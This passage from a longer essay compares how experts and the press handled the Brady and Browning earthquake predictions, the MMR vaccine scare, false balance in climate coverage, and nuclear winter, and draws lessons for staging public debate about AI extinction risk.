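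The American government had given conflicting messages. The council had rejected the prediction, but Krumpe, who also worked for the government, went on promoting it. Allen later complained that Krumpe saw himself as the protector of a "brilliant, young martyr". Peru's authorities had been ambivalent too. The council had also conceded, correctly, that a large earthquake could happen at any time. Brady, meanwhile, kept changing the details. In early 1981 he predicted two great earthquakes, on 10 August and 15 September. By April he had added an enormous foreshock on 28 June.

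The US embassy had asked for Filson's visit because it thought a seismologist's presence would calm people. He spent four days telling Peruvians that the council had rejected the prediction, and the newspapers put him on their front pages. No earthquake struck on Sunday, 28 June. *Expreso* filled its front page with the words "NO PASO NADA" (nothing happened), and the Peruvian authorities now rejected the prediction without reservation. The effect of Filson's visit cannot be separated from that of the day passing without an earthquake, but he clearly reached people whom the January verdict had not.

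By then Brady had moved the date again, to 10 July. Filson worried that if Brady could keep moving the date, he would "eventually get a hit" and people would think his theory had worked. Spence had already withdrawn his support. The Christian Science Monitor's *The perils of predicting earthquakes* reports that Brady wrote to his Peruvian colleagues on 20 July to say he could no longer maintain the prediction.

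Olson and Olson (2001), in *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction*, found that anxiety was widespread in Peru but that people did relatively little about it. Insurance coverage rose significantly, then fell back.

### Was the council hostile or just right?

*The Politics of Earthquake Prediction* (Olson, Podesta and Nigg, 1989), the main history of the affair, is by three social scientists. It concludes that seismologists treated Brady much as Thomas Kuhn said scientists treat people who threaten a paradigm, the assumptions that a field shares. Some evidence supports this conclusion. Spence said that the council had cut Brady off at every turn. Its members had made up their minds after one day, and they grew harsher the next day because of what they had read in the newspaper rather than Brady's arguments.

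Hough replies that the theory was bad. She says earthquakes of different sizes behave alike in many ways, but that doesn't make a rock burst a small earthquake if different processes cause them. The seismologist Keiiti Aki had found an error in Brady's work before the hearing, and there was no published paper on the newest version to check. Hough works for the USGS, and her account relies heavily on the memories of people who were on the council's side at the hearing. But she also talked to Brady, and her scientific objections don't depend on anyone's memory.

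Scientists are often rude about bad theories as well as revolutionary ones, so we can't infer much from their hostility to Brady alone. It is more revealing that he was hardly an outsider before he alarmed Lima. *Nature* published him in 1974, another journal carried his theory in several parts, and the report of a 1976 conference convened by Spence discussed it prominently. Many seismologists then shared his optimism about predicting earthquakes, and Hough says that his first paper was no weaker than plenty of others. The council seems to have been right about the science and careless about appearances. According to Sol and Turan, Allen himself later admitted that scientists and their institutions might not have served the Peruvian people well.

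### A prediction that seismologists hoped would blow away

Iben Browning, who had a doctorate in zoology, advised businesses on the climate, sold a newsletter and charged $2,500 for a lecture. He predicted that unusually strong tides pulling on the Earth's crust around 3 December 1990 would have a 50% chance of setting off an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 near New Madrid, a Missouri town of about 3,300 people. The location was believable because three earthquakes above magnitude 8 had struck the area in the winter of 1811–12.

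The fullest account is *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake*, by four seismologists (Spence, Herrmann, Johnston and colleagues, 1993). The lead author is the same William Spence who had backed Brady. The seismologists explain that the Sun and Moon stretch the solid Earth slightly, but that the tides of December 1990 were not unusual. The expected load was 1.006 times that of a peak in December 1982 and slightly below a peak in December 1964, and no significant earthquake occurred on either date. Seismologists at Memphis State University put the normal chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the New Madrid zone over any two days at about 1 in 60,000, so Browning was claiming that an ordinary high tide would make one 30,000 times more likely.

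Most people who believed Browning did so because they had heard that he had predicted the San Francisco earthquake of October 1989, not because of his argument about tides. David Stewart, a geophysicist who ran an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, said that Browning "verifiably has hit several home runs" and that his record could not be ignored. But a tape of Browning's talk showed that he had only said there would probably be several earthquakes above magnitude 6 around the world at about that time, and perhaps a volcano or two. About 110 earthquakes that large happen every year. If they are spread at random, any five-day period has nearly an 80% chance of including at least one.

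The Central United States Earthquake Consortium, which represents state emergency officials, asked the council on 18 May 1990 to evaluate the prediction. The council refused because it thought the prediction scientifically insignificant. It had treated most of the 300 or so predictions it had received since 1977 the same way. This was a sensible general policy, because an evaluation takes up experts' time and suggests that a claim deserves one. Many seismologists didn't want to "dignify" the prediction by replying at all, and "hoped it would eventually blow away".

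Robert Herrmann of Saint Louis University called the New Madrid prediction "alarmist and irresponsible" in January 1990, and in July seismologists in Memphis and St. Louis wrote a joint rebuttal. The *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* ran the headline "Prediction for Big Quake Attacked" on 14 July. A week later it ran "Quake Prediction Taken Seriously", according to a list of the paper's headlines in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Earthquake Prediction*. The second story relied on Stewart, and the Associated Press distributed it across the region.

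Spence and colleagues give several reasons why the rebuttals failed. The scientists did not coordinate them, and they explained themselves to emergency officials better than to reporters. They were reluctant to criticise Stewart, possibly out of collegiality or respect for academic freedom. Their message was also easy to misread. When they said that nobody can predict earthquakes, people took this to mean that Browning must be wrong. When they added that a damaging earthquake was always possible, people thought he might be right. The consortium created the same problem in its official policy by accepting that 3 December was no more dangerous than any other date, then warning that "every day that passes brings us one day closer to that event".

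The July rebuttal dealt clearly with the tides, but another weakness was that it left out Browning's supposed successes, which were the main reason people believed him. Anyone who found the tape could have checked them without knowing any seismology.

### What it cost to answer late

The USGS finally asked the council for a full evaluation on 20 September. Six days later a magnitude 4.7 earthquake shook the region, and coverage of the prediction increased sharply. The council's working group then wrote its report in less than two weeks, and the USGS released it on 18 October, five months after the consortium's request and about six and a half weeks before the predicted date. The group concluded that the prediction had no scientific validity and rejected Browning's claim about San Francisco. Three days later two newspapers revealed that Stewart had promoted a psychic's earthquake prediction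 in 1976.

The refutation was thorough and newspapers reported it widely, but schools announced closures faster than before. Most states in the region paid schools according to attendance, so a district that expected empty classrooms could lose money by opening. Each closure then looked like evidence that officials took the prediction seriously. News coverage reinforced itself in a similar way, according to Weathers (1991) in *How the media covered the “earthquake”*. Stories about Browning led people to buy insurance or plan trips out of town, and reporters then wrote about that.

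By early December Missouri homeowners had paid nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their policies. Up to 40,000 pupils in the state missed school on 3 December. The Peabody Hotel in Memphis, normally full before Christmas, was about 15% occupied. About 30 television and radio vans filled the streets of New Madrid, and there was a rumour that a St. Louis utility company had stockpiled 6,000 body bags. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or more occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

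Nobody knows how much of this an earlier report would have prevented. The insurance was not wasted either, since seismologists gave about even odds of a magnitude 6 earthquake in the area within 15 to 30 years. The director of public safety in Sikeston, Missouri, said that even if Browning was wrong he was "doing a great service for emergency preparedness". Sol and Turan object that officials who think like this, even if they mean well, use people's fear as a tool and ignore the side effects. People who prepare for a date may also stop when it passes. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards.

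Most of the organisations that handed out safety leaflets didn't mention that scientists had rejected the prediction, so the leaflets seemed to confirm it. Only Memphis State University routinely included a rebuttal. Spence and colleagues, who included Arch Johnston, the head of the Memphis centre, had a "strong, but subjective, impression" that people around Memphis were calmer as a result. But Weathers, who edited manuscripts for a Memphis magazine, remembered nightmares and cancelled charity events, so Memphis was at best calmer than its neighbours.

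Seismologists and journalists blamed each other. In *Seismologists Grumble About `Quack' Quake Predictions*, Martello quoted the geologist Max Wyss as saying that seismologists were "very angry with the news media". Wyss complained that reporters hadn't bothered to check whether the forecast was valid. In *Earthquake Rumblings*, Gever replied that the charge stunned him, but conceded that the media might have overplayed the affair.

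Reporters had quoted sceptical experts from the start. Weathers says the first Memphis story, in November 1989, included several. NASW's *Research On Reporting* describes a study of newspaper coverage of three maverick theories, one of them Browning's. Of the 44 journalists who returned usable questionnaires, 78% thought the theorists and their theories were not credible, yet most of the stories were more supportive than critical. Evidently a reporter can disbelieve a claim, quote people who reject it, and still leave readers thinking it has some merit.

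### Comparing the two verdicts

| | Lima | New Madrid |
|---|---|---|
| **Form of review** | Public hearing with Brady present | Written review, after a phone call and a letter from Browning |
| **From first press reports to verdict** | About 14 months | Nearly 11 months |
| **From verdict to the first critical date** | Five months | Six and a half weeks |
| **What the experts had beforehand** | Brady's older papers, but not his current theory | Browning's newsletters, talks and tables |
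| **Who spoke to the press before the verdict** | Allen, Brady and Spence | Browning, Stewart and seismologists acting separately |
| **Effect on frightened people** | Little until Filson's visit and the quiet day in June | Many waited until 3 December |

Spence and colleagues mainly recommend speed. They want press officers to warn their agencies when coverage of an unsound prediction starts to grow, so that a small team can respond at once and keep responding until the coverage ends. This seems right but incomplete. The council had asked whether Browning's idea deserved scientific attention, but by the summer it should have been asking how many people believed him. Even a claim with no scientific merit may need a public answer, which scientists can give without granting the claim a hearing.

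But speed would not have been enough. The Lima verdict came five months before the predicted earthquake and still did little to calm people. A scientist's visit to Lima seems to have helped, as did the Peruvian authorities finally agreeing with him. Around Memphis, if the authors' impression is right, it helped to include a rebuttal in the leaflet that worried people were already requesting. Both efforts brought the verdict to the people who were afraid, instead of relying on them to hear about it. The evidence is thin because nobody measured the effect in either place.

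The comparison also shows that a hearing is worth the trouble mainly when questioning may bring out something that the documents don't show, as it did with Brady's equation. The New Madrid group worked mostly from documents. It set out what a prediction must contain (a place, a time, a size, a probability and a scientific basis) and pieced Browning's together from a year of talks and interviews. This was quick and gave reporters no scene to describe as a persecution. But the day after the report came out, Stewart said that Browning had "yet to be properly scrutinized by the scientific community". Brady's hearing didn't prevent complaints either. His supporters couldn't say that he had been denied a chance to speak, so they complained about how the council had treated him.

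Brady and Browning had both named dates, and the passing of those dates did more to end the fear than the experts had. Brady had said he would withdraw his prediction if the first shock did not come, and he eventually did. Nobody can settle the AI extinction claim this way, because it has no date on which it would fail. Ten years without a disaster would not refute someone who expects it in the eleventh. The experts who reviewed nuclear winter had a similar problem, since only a nuclear war could have tested it fully. A council that questioned people about AI could ask them for smaller, dated predictions, such as what AI systems will be able to do in two years, and ask what they would change their minds about if those predictions failed. This would test parts of the argument for extinction, but the council would still have to reach its verdict without a date that could settle the whole claim.

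## Equal time in the news: the MMR vaccine and climate change

The fear that Iben Browning caused in Missouri mostly ended when his predicted date passed. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism had no such date, but within a few years researchers had tested it by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children, and they found no link. By then about half of British adults thought the evidence was evenly split, probably in part because journalists had presented the opposing views side by side. American newspapers had covered climate change in much the same way, but in that case the dissenters said there was nothing to worry about.

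### Twelve children and a press conference

On 28 February 1998 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and 12 co-authors. They described 12 children with inflamed intestines, most of whom had a form of autism in which a child loses skills such as speech. According to The Open University's *The MMR vaccine* (2016), the parents or doctors of eight of them said the behavioural problems had begun within two weeks of vaccination. Wakefield and his co-authors wrote that they "did not prove an association" with the vaccine.

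Wakefield went much further at the press conference, telling reporters that "one more case of this is too many" and that he could not support giving the three vaccines in combination until the issue was resolved. He wanted doctors to give them separately. Lewis and Speers, in *Misleading media reporting?*, point out that his co-authors did not endorse this and that no data showed separate vaccines to be safer. The journal's referees had approved a cautious paper about bowels, but nobody had reviewed the advice to parents that made the news.

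*The Lancet* had printed a rebuttal in the same issue. Robert Chen and Frank DeStefano, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, noted that about 600,000 British children a year received a first dose of MMR, mostly in the second year of life, when signs of autism also tend to appear. Some cases would therefore follow the vaccine by chance.

The Medical Research Council later put the rate of autism at about 6 in 1,000 children, which would be 3,600 in a group of 600,000. If their parents first noticed something wrong at random times during that year, one in 26 would notice it in any given fortnight. By this rough calculation, even a harmless vaccine would seem to cause autism within two weeks in about 140 children a year. A clinic known for its interest in the subject could easily see eight of them.

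Chen and DeStefano also objected that behavioural changes came before bowel symptoms in almost all the cases, whereas Wakefield's theory required the bowel damage to come first. They warned that a scare like this could "snowball into societal tragedies".

A host could hardly arrange a quicker or better-informed reply than this commentary. Yet The Open University also records that Richard Horton, the journal's editor, later conceded that publication had given the paper "more credibility than it deserved as evidence". We would expect this from Neil Levy's argument about invitations. The commentary addressed Wakefield's evidence, but *The Lancet* had still chosen to print his paper, and few newspaper readers would have seen the commentary.

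*The Lancet* didn't have to reject Wakefield's paper just because it was small and had no control group. In December 1961 the journal printed a short letter from William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had seen severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He had no control group either, and he was right. But McBride asked whether other doctors had seen the same thing, which they could check. *The Lancet* could have defended publishing Wakefield's cases as a similar question. The press conference is much harder to defend, because Wakefield used it to recommend a change in vaccination before anyone had an answer.

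### How the two sides looked in 2002

Scientists examined the claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism fairly quickly. In March 1998 the Medical Research Council brought together 37 experts, who concluded that there was no link. A 1999 study of 498 cases of autism in and around north London found no sudden rise in diagnoses after MMR was introduced and no clustering of symptoms after vaccination. In November 2002 a Danish study of half a million children found that autism was no more common in vaccinated children than in unvaccinated children.

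Coverage peaked in February 2002, when most of this evidence was already available. Measles broke out in south London, and the BBC programme *Panorama* gave a largely sympathetic account of Wakefield's hypothesis. Reporters kept asking whether the prime minister, Tony Blair, had had his baby son Leo vaccinated, and Blair said this was a private matter.

Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, in *Towards a better map*, analysed 561 press, television and radio reports about MMR from late January to mid-September 2002, more than half of which appeared in the first month. Over two-thirds of the reports mentioned a possible link with autism or a related bowel disease. Lewis and Speers, writing about the same data, say that only 37% mentioned the evidence that the vaccine was safe. Television reports mentioned it most often, in about half of cases. Even when reporters mentioned the evidence, they usually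 gave no idea how much of it there was. In a typical sentence, ministers or health chiefs "insist" that the vaccine is safe, while some doctors or some research link it to autism.

Nearly all medical experts supported the MMR vaccine, so journalists often turned to parents for the opposing view. The parents they quoted were five times as likely to speak against the vaccine as for it, although most parents still chose it for their children. Even with equal time, an official talking about vaccination rates was at a disadvantage against a mother whose child was ill, and the coverage did not reflect how much evidence each side had.

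This kind of balance also made Wakefield's proposal of separate vaccines look like a sensible compromise, because someone who thinks both sides have a point will naturally look for something in between. Separate vaccines came up in 58% of the reports, and about a third of the people surveyed said they would choose them. But this was the least tested of the options. Nobody had properly tested giving the three vaccines separately, and children would have waited longer for protection.

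Journalists had reason to distrust official reassurance. British governments had told people for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans. Only 13% of the MMR reports mentioned this, but Lewis and Speers think it shaped how many journalists saw the story. If so, the failure to warn people about beef made the false alarm about MMR easier to believe.

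Lewis and Speers cite an article by Bernard Dixon, who defended the press and thought that most newspapers had tried to be rational and balanced and had largely succeeded. They reply that Dixon looked at only four papers and left out *The Sun* and the *Daily Mail*, the two most popular, both of which campaigned for single vaccines. Dixon could also be right that most newspapers tried to be balanced, but the balance itself was the problem.

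### What people took from it

Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers surveyed about 1,000 British adults in April 2002 and another 1,000 in October.

| | April | October |
|---|---|---|
| Thought there was equal evidence on both sides | 39% | 53% |
| Thought most research supported Wakefield's claim | 25% | 20% |
| Would choose the combined MMR vaccine | 53% | 47% |

In October fewer than one in four people surveyed knew that most of the evidence was against a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The share who thought the evidence was equally balanced had risen by 14 percentage points, more than for any other answer on scientific knowledge in the surveys. Fewer people than before gave the right answer, but fewer also thought that most of the evidence supported a link.

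Some reporters had done what advocates of weight-of-evidence reporting recommend. Hargreaves and colleagues quote a BBC report that contrasted the "vast array of medical experts" who thought MMR safe with Wakefield, who had the support of a minority of parents. They think people heard only that there were two bodies of evidence. If they are right, a sentence about the weight of evidence does little good in a story otherwise framed as a contest. Psychologists have since tested this idea in the laboratory.

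The surveys cannot show that coverage caused the belief, because they had no comparison group of people who had missed the news. The timing also fits a causal link slightly less well, because most of the reports came out before the April survey and the belief in equal evidence grew after it, as coverage declined. Perhaps people forgot the details and remembered the outline. If so, an organiser could not rely on a caveat to correct a false impression, because a caveat is the sort of detail people forget.

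### Vaccination falls and recovers

The UK Parliament has published a minister's table showing the share of English children who had received MMR by their second birthday, for each year up to 2002–03. Later figures come from two official releases, *Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years* (2013) and *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026), and a note from NHS Digital.

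| Year | Vaccinated by age two | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 91.9% | |
| 1997–98 | 90.8% | Wakefield's paper appeared near the end of the year |
| 2000–01 | 87.4% | |
| 2001–02 | 84.1% | *Panorama* and the Leo Blair story |
| 2002–03 | 81.8% | |
| 2003–04 | 79.9% | Most of the authors withdrew their interpretation |
| 2012–13 | 92.3% | |
| 2013–14 | 92.7% | Highest level on record |
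| 2025–26 | 87.9% | |

Each year 600,000 children are due the vaccine, so a fall of 12 percentage points in uptake leaves roughly 70,000 more of them unprotected at the age of two. *Mitigating Vaccine Hesitancy and Building Trust to Prevent Future Measles Outbreaks* reports a steep rise in measles in 2013, which researchers attributed to adolescents who had missed the vaccine up to 15 years earlier, when a false alarm frightened their parents.

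Uptake fell by 3.4 percentage points in the three years after 1997–98 and by 7.5 points in the next three. Most of the fall therefore came around the heavy coverage of 2002, not straight after the journal paper. This is consistent with the news doing more damage than the journal, although parents' worries also prompted coverage. The best evidence that coverage mattered comes from South Wales, where the *Evening Post* spent three months questioning the vaccine. Uptake in the areas it served fell significantly compared with the local average.

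News reports of falling MMR uptake may have lowered it further. When the story peaked, uptake had dropped about 6% over five years, but ITV News told viewers that the rate was down to 65% in parts of London, and fewer than one in six people surveyed knew the true size of the decline. Missouri's school closures in 1990 had a similar effect. In both cases, each family or school board that acted on the fear gave others a reason to take it seriously.

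The Lancet took 12 years to retract the paper fully. In February 2004 the journalist Brian Deer reported in the *Sunday Times* that Wakefield had been paid to do research for lawyers preparing a case against the vaccine's makers. Ten of the authors then published *Retraction of an interpretation* (2004), which withdrew the suggestion of a link but not the findings about the children's intestines. The Lancet's *Retraction* (2010) withdrew the whole paper after a judgment by the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. The editors said the authors had made false claims about how the children came to the clinic and about ethical approval.

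By then uptake had been above its low point for six years, so the retraction cannot have started the recovery. The 2004 revelations may have helped, since they were about the source rather than the science, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the Danish study, the return of measles or boredom with the story. The recent decline probably has other causes too. In 2025–26 uptake was 91.0% in the 30 least deprived local authorities and 84.3% in the 30 most deprived.

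### When the minority says there is no danger

Two-sided reporting on the MMR vaccine made people more afraid than the evidence warranted. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) found that journalists covered global warming the same way, which probably made people less worried.

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories, not counting opinion pieces and letters, that mentioned "global warming" between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American papers: the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. They classified the stories by how each one treated the human contribution to warming. A story was "balanced" if it gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained all of the warming. In a trial run, the brothers coded articles separately and agreed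 93% of the time.

| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 relevant stories |
|---|---|
| Gave only the view that humans contribute | 5.88% |
| Gave both views but emphasised that humans contribute | 35.29% |
| Gave both views roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Gave both views but emphasised doubt | 6.18% |

In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human contribution to climate change. This changed in 1990 as the subject became more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Boykoff and Boykoff quote an earlier study that called balance "a surrogate for validity checks", because a reporter without the time or training to judge a claim can instead call someone who disagrees with it.

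Other people can exploit journalists' habit of giving both sides equal time. In 1998 the *New York Times* reported on a leaked plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative research groups to recruit and train scientists who shared the industry's views. The plan had a media budget of $600,000. The planners meant to judge their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science, so an article could count as a success even if it didn't side with them.

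Whether all these stories were biased depends on what scientists agreed on at the time, and Boykoff and Boykoff are a little too confident about that agreement. They mostly took the scientific view from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments. But in its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said that the warming so far was about as large as natural variability. It did not report a "discernible" human influence until its second report, around the end of 1995. A reporter who gave both explanations in 1991 was closer to the science than one who did so in 2001, but Boykoff and Boykoff coded their stories the same way.

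Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that there was false balance about the science but objects that the Boykoff brothers' study confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. The brothers also coded what the stories said about action, and found that 78% of those they could code gave balanced attention to cautious and urgent, voluntary and mandatory measures. They counted this as a failure too, because they thought scientists agreed that mandatory action was needed. The objection seems right. Physics can show that emissions warm the planet, but whether a government should tax them also depends on costs, fairness and what other countries will do, so people who understand the science can still disagree about the tax.

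Newspaper coverage of climate change later became more accurate. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. About 90% represented the human contribution accurately, and accuracy rose over time. It was lower in some conservative papers, including Britain's *Daily Mail* and Canada's *National Post*. The 2004 study covered a different set of newspapers, so comparing the two percentages does not measure change over time. But the old pattern, in which most stories gave both sides roughly equal attention, had clearly gone.

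Dissenters still got plenty of attention. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 expert climate scientists across about 100,000 media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists, but in only 1% more in 30 mainstream outlets, according to Carne's *New and old media give climate contrarians visibility*. Only 224 of the contrarians had published a scientific paper, according to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Receive More Media Attention Than Climate Scientists* (2019). In the mainstream outlets, the 224 most elite scientists were mentioned 38% more often than those 224 contrarians.

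It is easy to read too much into these numbers. An article that names a contrarian to refute him still counts as visibility. The contrarians were listed because they were prominent, whereas a leading scientist may never speak to a reporter. There are also far more than 386 climate scientists, so near-equal mentions for the two lists don't mean that the two camps got equal coverage. The larger gap outside the mainstream outlets tells us more. Editors who drop false balance don't control blogs, and a dissenter with a following can reach readers without those editors.

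### The BBC stops looking for an opponent

The BBC covered both the MMR vaccine and climate change badly, and it has changed its policy on balance more openly than most broadcasters. In his 2011 review for the BBC Trust, the geneticist Steve Jones praised most of its science coverage but found that programme makers applied the impartiality rule too rigidly and so gave marginal opinions more attention than they deserved.

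The BBC took some years to apply his remedy, due weight, consistently. In February 2014 the radio programme *Today* had Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor of the exchequer and a prominent climate sceptic, discuss floods with the climate scientist Brian Hoskins. The BBC's complaints unit later found fault with the item. In August 2017 *Today* interviewed Lawson again, this time without a scientist, and he said that average world temperatures had slightly declined over the previous ten years. That was false, and the presenter did not correct him. The broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, ruled in 2018 that the BBC had broken its rules on accuracy. A better-prepared presenter would have corrected the error in the second interview, but would not have fixed the problem with the first, which made Lawson look like an expert's equal.

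In September 2018 Fran Unsworth, the BBC's director of news, sent staff a guidance note, which Carbon Brief published. She admitted that the BBC got climate coverage wrong too often. Journalists, she wrote, did not need to include outright deniers to be impartial, just as they would not invite someone to deny the score of a football match after the referee had spoken. A programme might still have a reason to interview a denier, provided that the interviewer knew enough to challenge them, and journalists could still cover debates about how fast the climate would change and what to do about it.

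The BBC's editorial guidelines still ask for due weight instead of equal time, and say that a minority view need not get as much weight as the prevailing consensus. This works for climate change because the IPCC comes as close to a referee as any science has, with hundreds of authors, several rounds of review and a published assessment every six or seven years. In a field without such a body, an editor who leaves out one side is deciding the scientific dispute herself.

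### Can a consensus be too calm?

Deferring to a consensus is safe only if the people who form it are not biased in one direction. Brysse and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?*, argued that climate scientists tend to understate risks, although sceptics have long accused them of exaggerating. Scientists value restraint and fear looking like alarmists, so they demand stronger evidence for a frightening result than for a mild one. If everyone does this, the combined estimate will be too low, even though each person thinks they are being careful.

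Sea level is the clearest example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because nobody could model that well. The IPCC stated this in the report, but many people quoted the range without the warning. Its next report, in 2013, gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres. Leaving out a process because it is poorly understood amounts to assuming that it will contribute nothing, even though the omission sounds neutral.

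Brysse and colleagues chose their examples, and others point the other way. The same round of IPCC reports in 2007 contained a badly exaggerated claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Global temperature, the best-studied quantity, has mostly risen about as fast as scientists predicted. So the caution is probably real, but it shows up mainly in estimates of things that scientists don't understand well, such as ice sheets, and the worst outcomes depend on those things.

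In *Climate Endgame*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) argued that climate change could conceivably lead to the collapse of societies or even human extinction, and that researchers had neglected these possibilities. They did not say that such outcomes were likely. They called for a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change and for research into how warming might cause mass deaths, for example through famine or war, and how one disaster might set off others.

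Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in the same journal with *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They argued that researchers had already studied extreme climate futures too much. Much of the literature used a very high emissions scenario that no longer looked plausible, because it assumed enormous growth in coal burning. They also pointed out that false alarms about catastrophe can do terrible harm. Exaggerated fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, for example, helped to justify forced sterilisations and abortions. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were still neglected and that it was safe to study them.

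The two sides were partly talking about different things. Burgess and colleagues were right that many studies start from extreme emissions, but that doesn't mean that many studies look at social collapse. A researcher can feed a very high emissions scenario into a model and report the effect on wheat yields without asking whether hungry countries would go to war. Warming could also turn out worse than expected under moderate emissions, if the climate is more sensitive than most scientists think. The two sides still disagree about how the public hears such research, since news that scientists are studying extinction can easily turn into a headline saying they expect it.

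Still, the exchange was a better way to give a frightening claim a platform than the events of 1998. Kemp and colleagues asked for research and did not tell the public to act on a possibility. Their critics were named experts who answered in the same journal, where Kemp and colleagues had to respond. It helped that they accepted the mainstream science on warming, so readers did not have to choose between them and the IPCC.

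### What carries over to a divided field

Under the BBC's 2018 policy, an editor may leave out an outright climate denier because the question he disputes has been settled by the people whose job was to settle it. No comparable body has settled whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, so the policy does not suit a conference debate on that question. The organizers would first have to decide which side was wrong.

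The advice to wait doesn't carry over to claims about human extinction either. Almost half the people in the October 2002 survey thought that when a scientist contradicts the prevailing view, the media should wait for other studies to confirm the finding before reporting it. That would have been an excellent rule for MMR, because the studies were feasible and took only a few years. But no trial can test human extinction, so a scientific society that waited for the whole claim to be confirmed would have to wait until the disaster happened.

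The way audiences simplify a dispute is more likely to carry over to AI. In 2002 many people took a lopsided body of evidence to be evenly split. Someone who watches one believer debate one denier about AI could easily conclude that half of experts expect extinction and half think it impossible, although the typical researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance at about 5%. To avoid this, an organiser could build the session around the range of opinion and include a speaker who thinks the danger is real but unlikely. Audiences would probably overlook a sentence about the range in the introduction, as many did the BBC's mention of a "vast array of medical experts".

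Inkstain's distinction is also useful for a panel on "AI doom", where the audience can easily treat three questions as one: whether the catastrophe could happen, how likely it is, and what governments should do about it. Experts who largely agree on the first may still disagree widely on the third. A programme committee can separate the questions by giving each its own session, or at least by telling speakers which one to discuss.

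Finally, a host can plan for press coverage. *The Lancet* reviewed Wakefield's paper and printed a good reply to it, but reporters got their story from the press conference. Although a scientific body cannot stop its speakers from talking to journalists, it can make sure the critic is at the press conference too. It can also say in its own press release which of the speaker's claims the referees examined and which are only the speaker's opinion.

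## Nuclear winter and mirror bacteria: alarms raised by scientists themselves

On 30 October 1983, more than 10 million Americans received a Sunday magazine with a cover story by Carl Sagan on whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. Sagan, who had argued against Velikovsky at the AAAS nine years earlier, introduced the public to nuclear winter, the claim that smoke from burning cities could block out the sun and freeze the land for months. *Science* published the research behind the article 54 days later.

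In December 2024 another group of scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life. They published their full argument the same day. Both groups had better credentials than Brady or Browning, and both described a danger that nobody could test without risking the disaster.

### How smoke could cool the Earth

The idea of nuclear winter came out of work on ozone loss. In 1982 the Swedish journal *Ambio* was planning an issue on nuclear war and asked Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, to write about the atmosphere. According to Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988), the journalist Jonathan Schell had recently argued that a nuclear war could end human life by destroying the ozone layer. Crutzen and his colleague John Birks found that this threat had mostly gone, because the superpowers were replacing their biggest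 bombs with smaller ones that would carry less ozone-destroying gas up to the ozone layer. They also calculated the effect of smoke from the fires and found that it could absorb much of the sunlight.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then calculated how the smoke would affect temperatures. Soot absorbs visible sunlight but lets much of the heat from the ground escape, so the upper air warms and the surface cools. Rain soon washes out soot that stays low, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain for years. The team's main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons, equal to about 400,000 Hiroshima bombs. They calculated that land temperatures would fall to about −20°C within a month and stay below normal for 300 days, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024).

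### Review in April, publicity in October

Sagan wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) that almost 100 scientists examined the nuclear winter findings at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April 1983. The organisers kept the press out. Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, later told Martin that Turco's group revised their draft after receiving comments. The group corrected a factor-of-two error in the smoke density and cut the main scenario from 10,000 to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted cooling stayed the same.

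The organisers of a public conference planned for the autumn hired a public-relations agency that same April, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account in a libertarian magazine. The conference opened in Washington on 31 October, the day after Sagan's magazine article appeared. Sagan told scientists and reporters that he wished his news were "only a ghost story", as Fellman recalled in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. Scientists in Moscow took part by television link.

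Invited scientists had met six months before Sagan (1983) published his magazine article *Nuclear Winter*, and *Science* had the underlying papers in press. It is therefore not quite right to say, as people often do, that he went to the public before peer review. But readers who doubted the claim had to wait almost eight weeks to see the calculations. Sagan did admit in the article that nobody knew how many megatons a real war would involve.

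Sagan used his fame because he believed that a scientific paper alone would not change the minds of some members of the Reagan administration, who thought that the United States could survive or even win a nuclear war. His prominence also protected his colleagues Toon, Ackerman and Pollack. They worked at a NASA research centre whose director was terrified of antagonising the administration, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Sagan persuaded the director to drop his objections.

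### Criticism of the science

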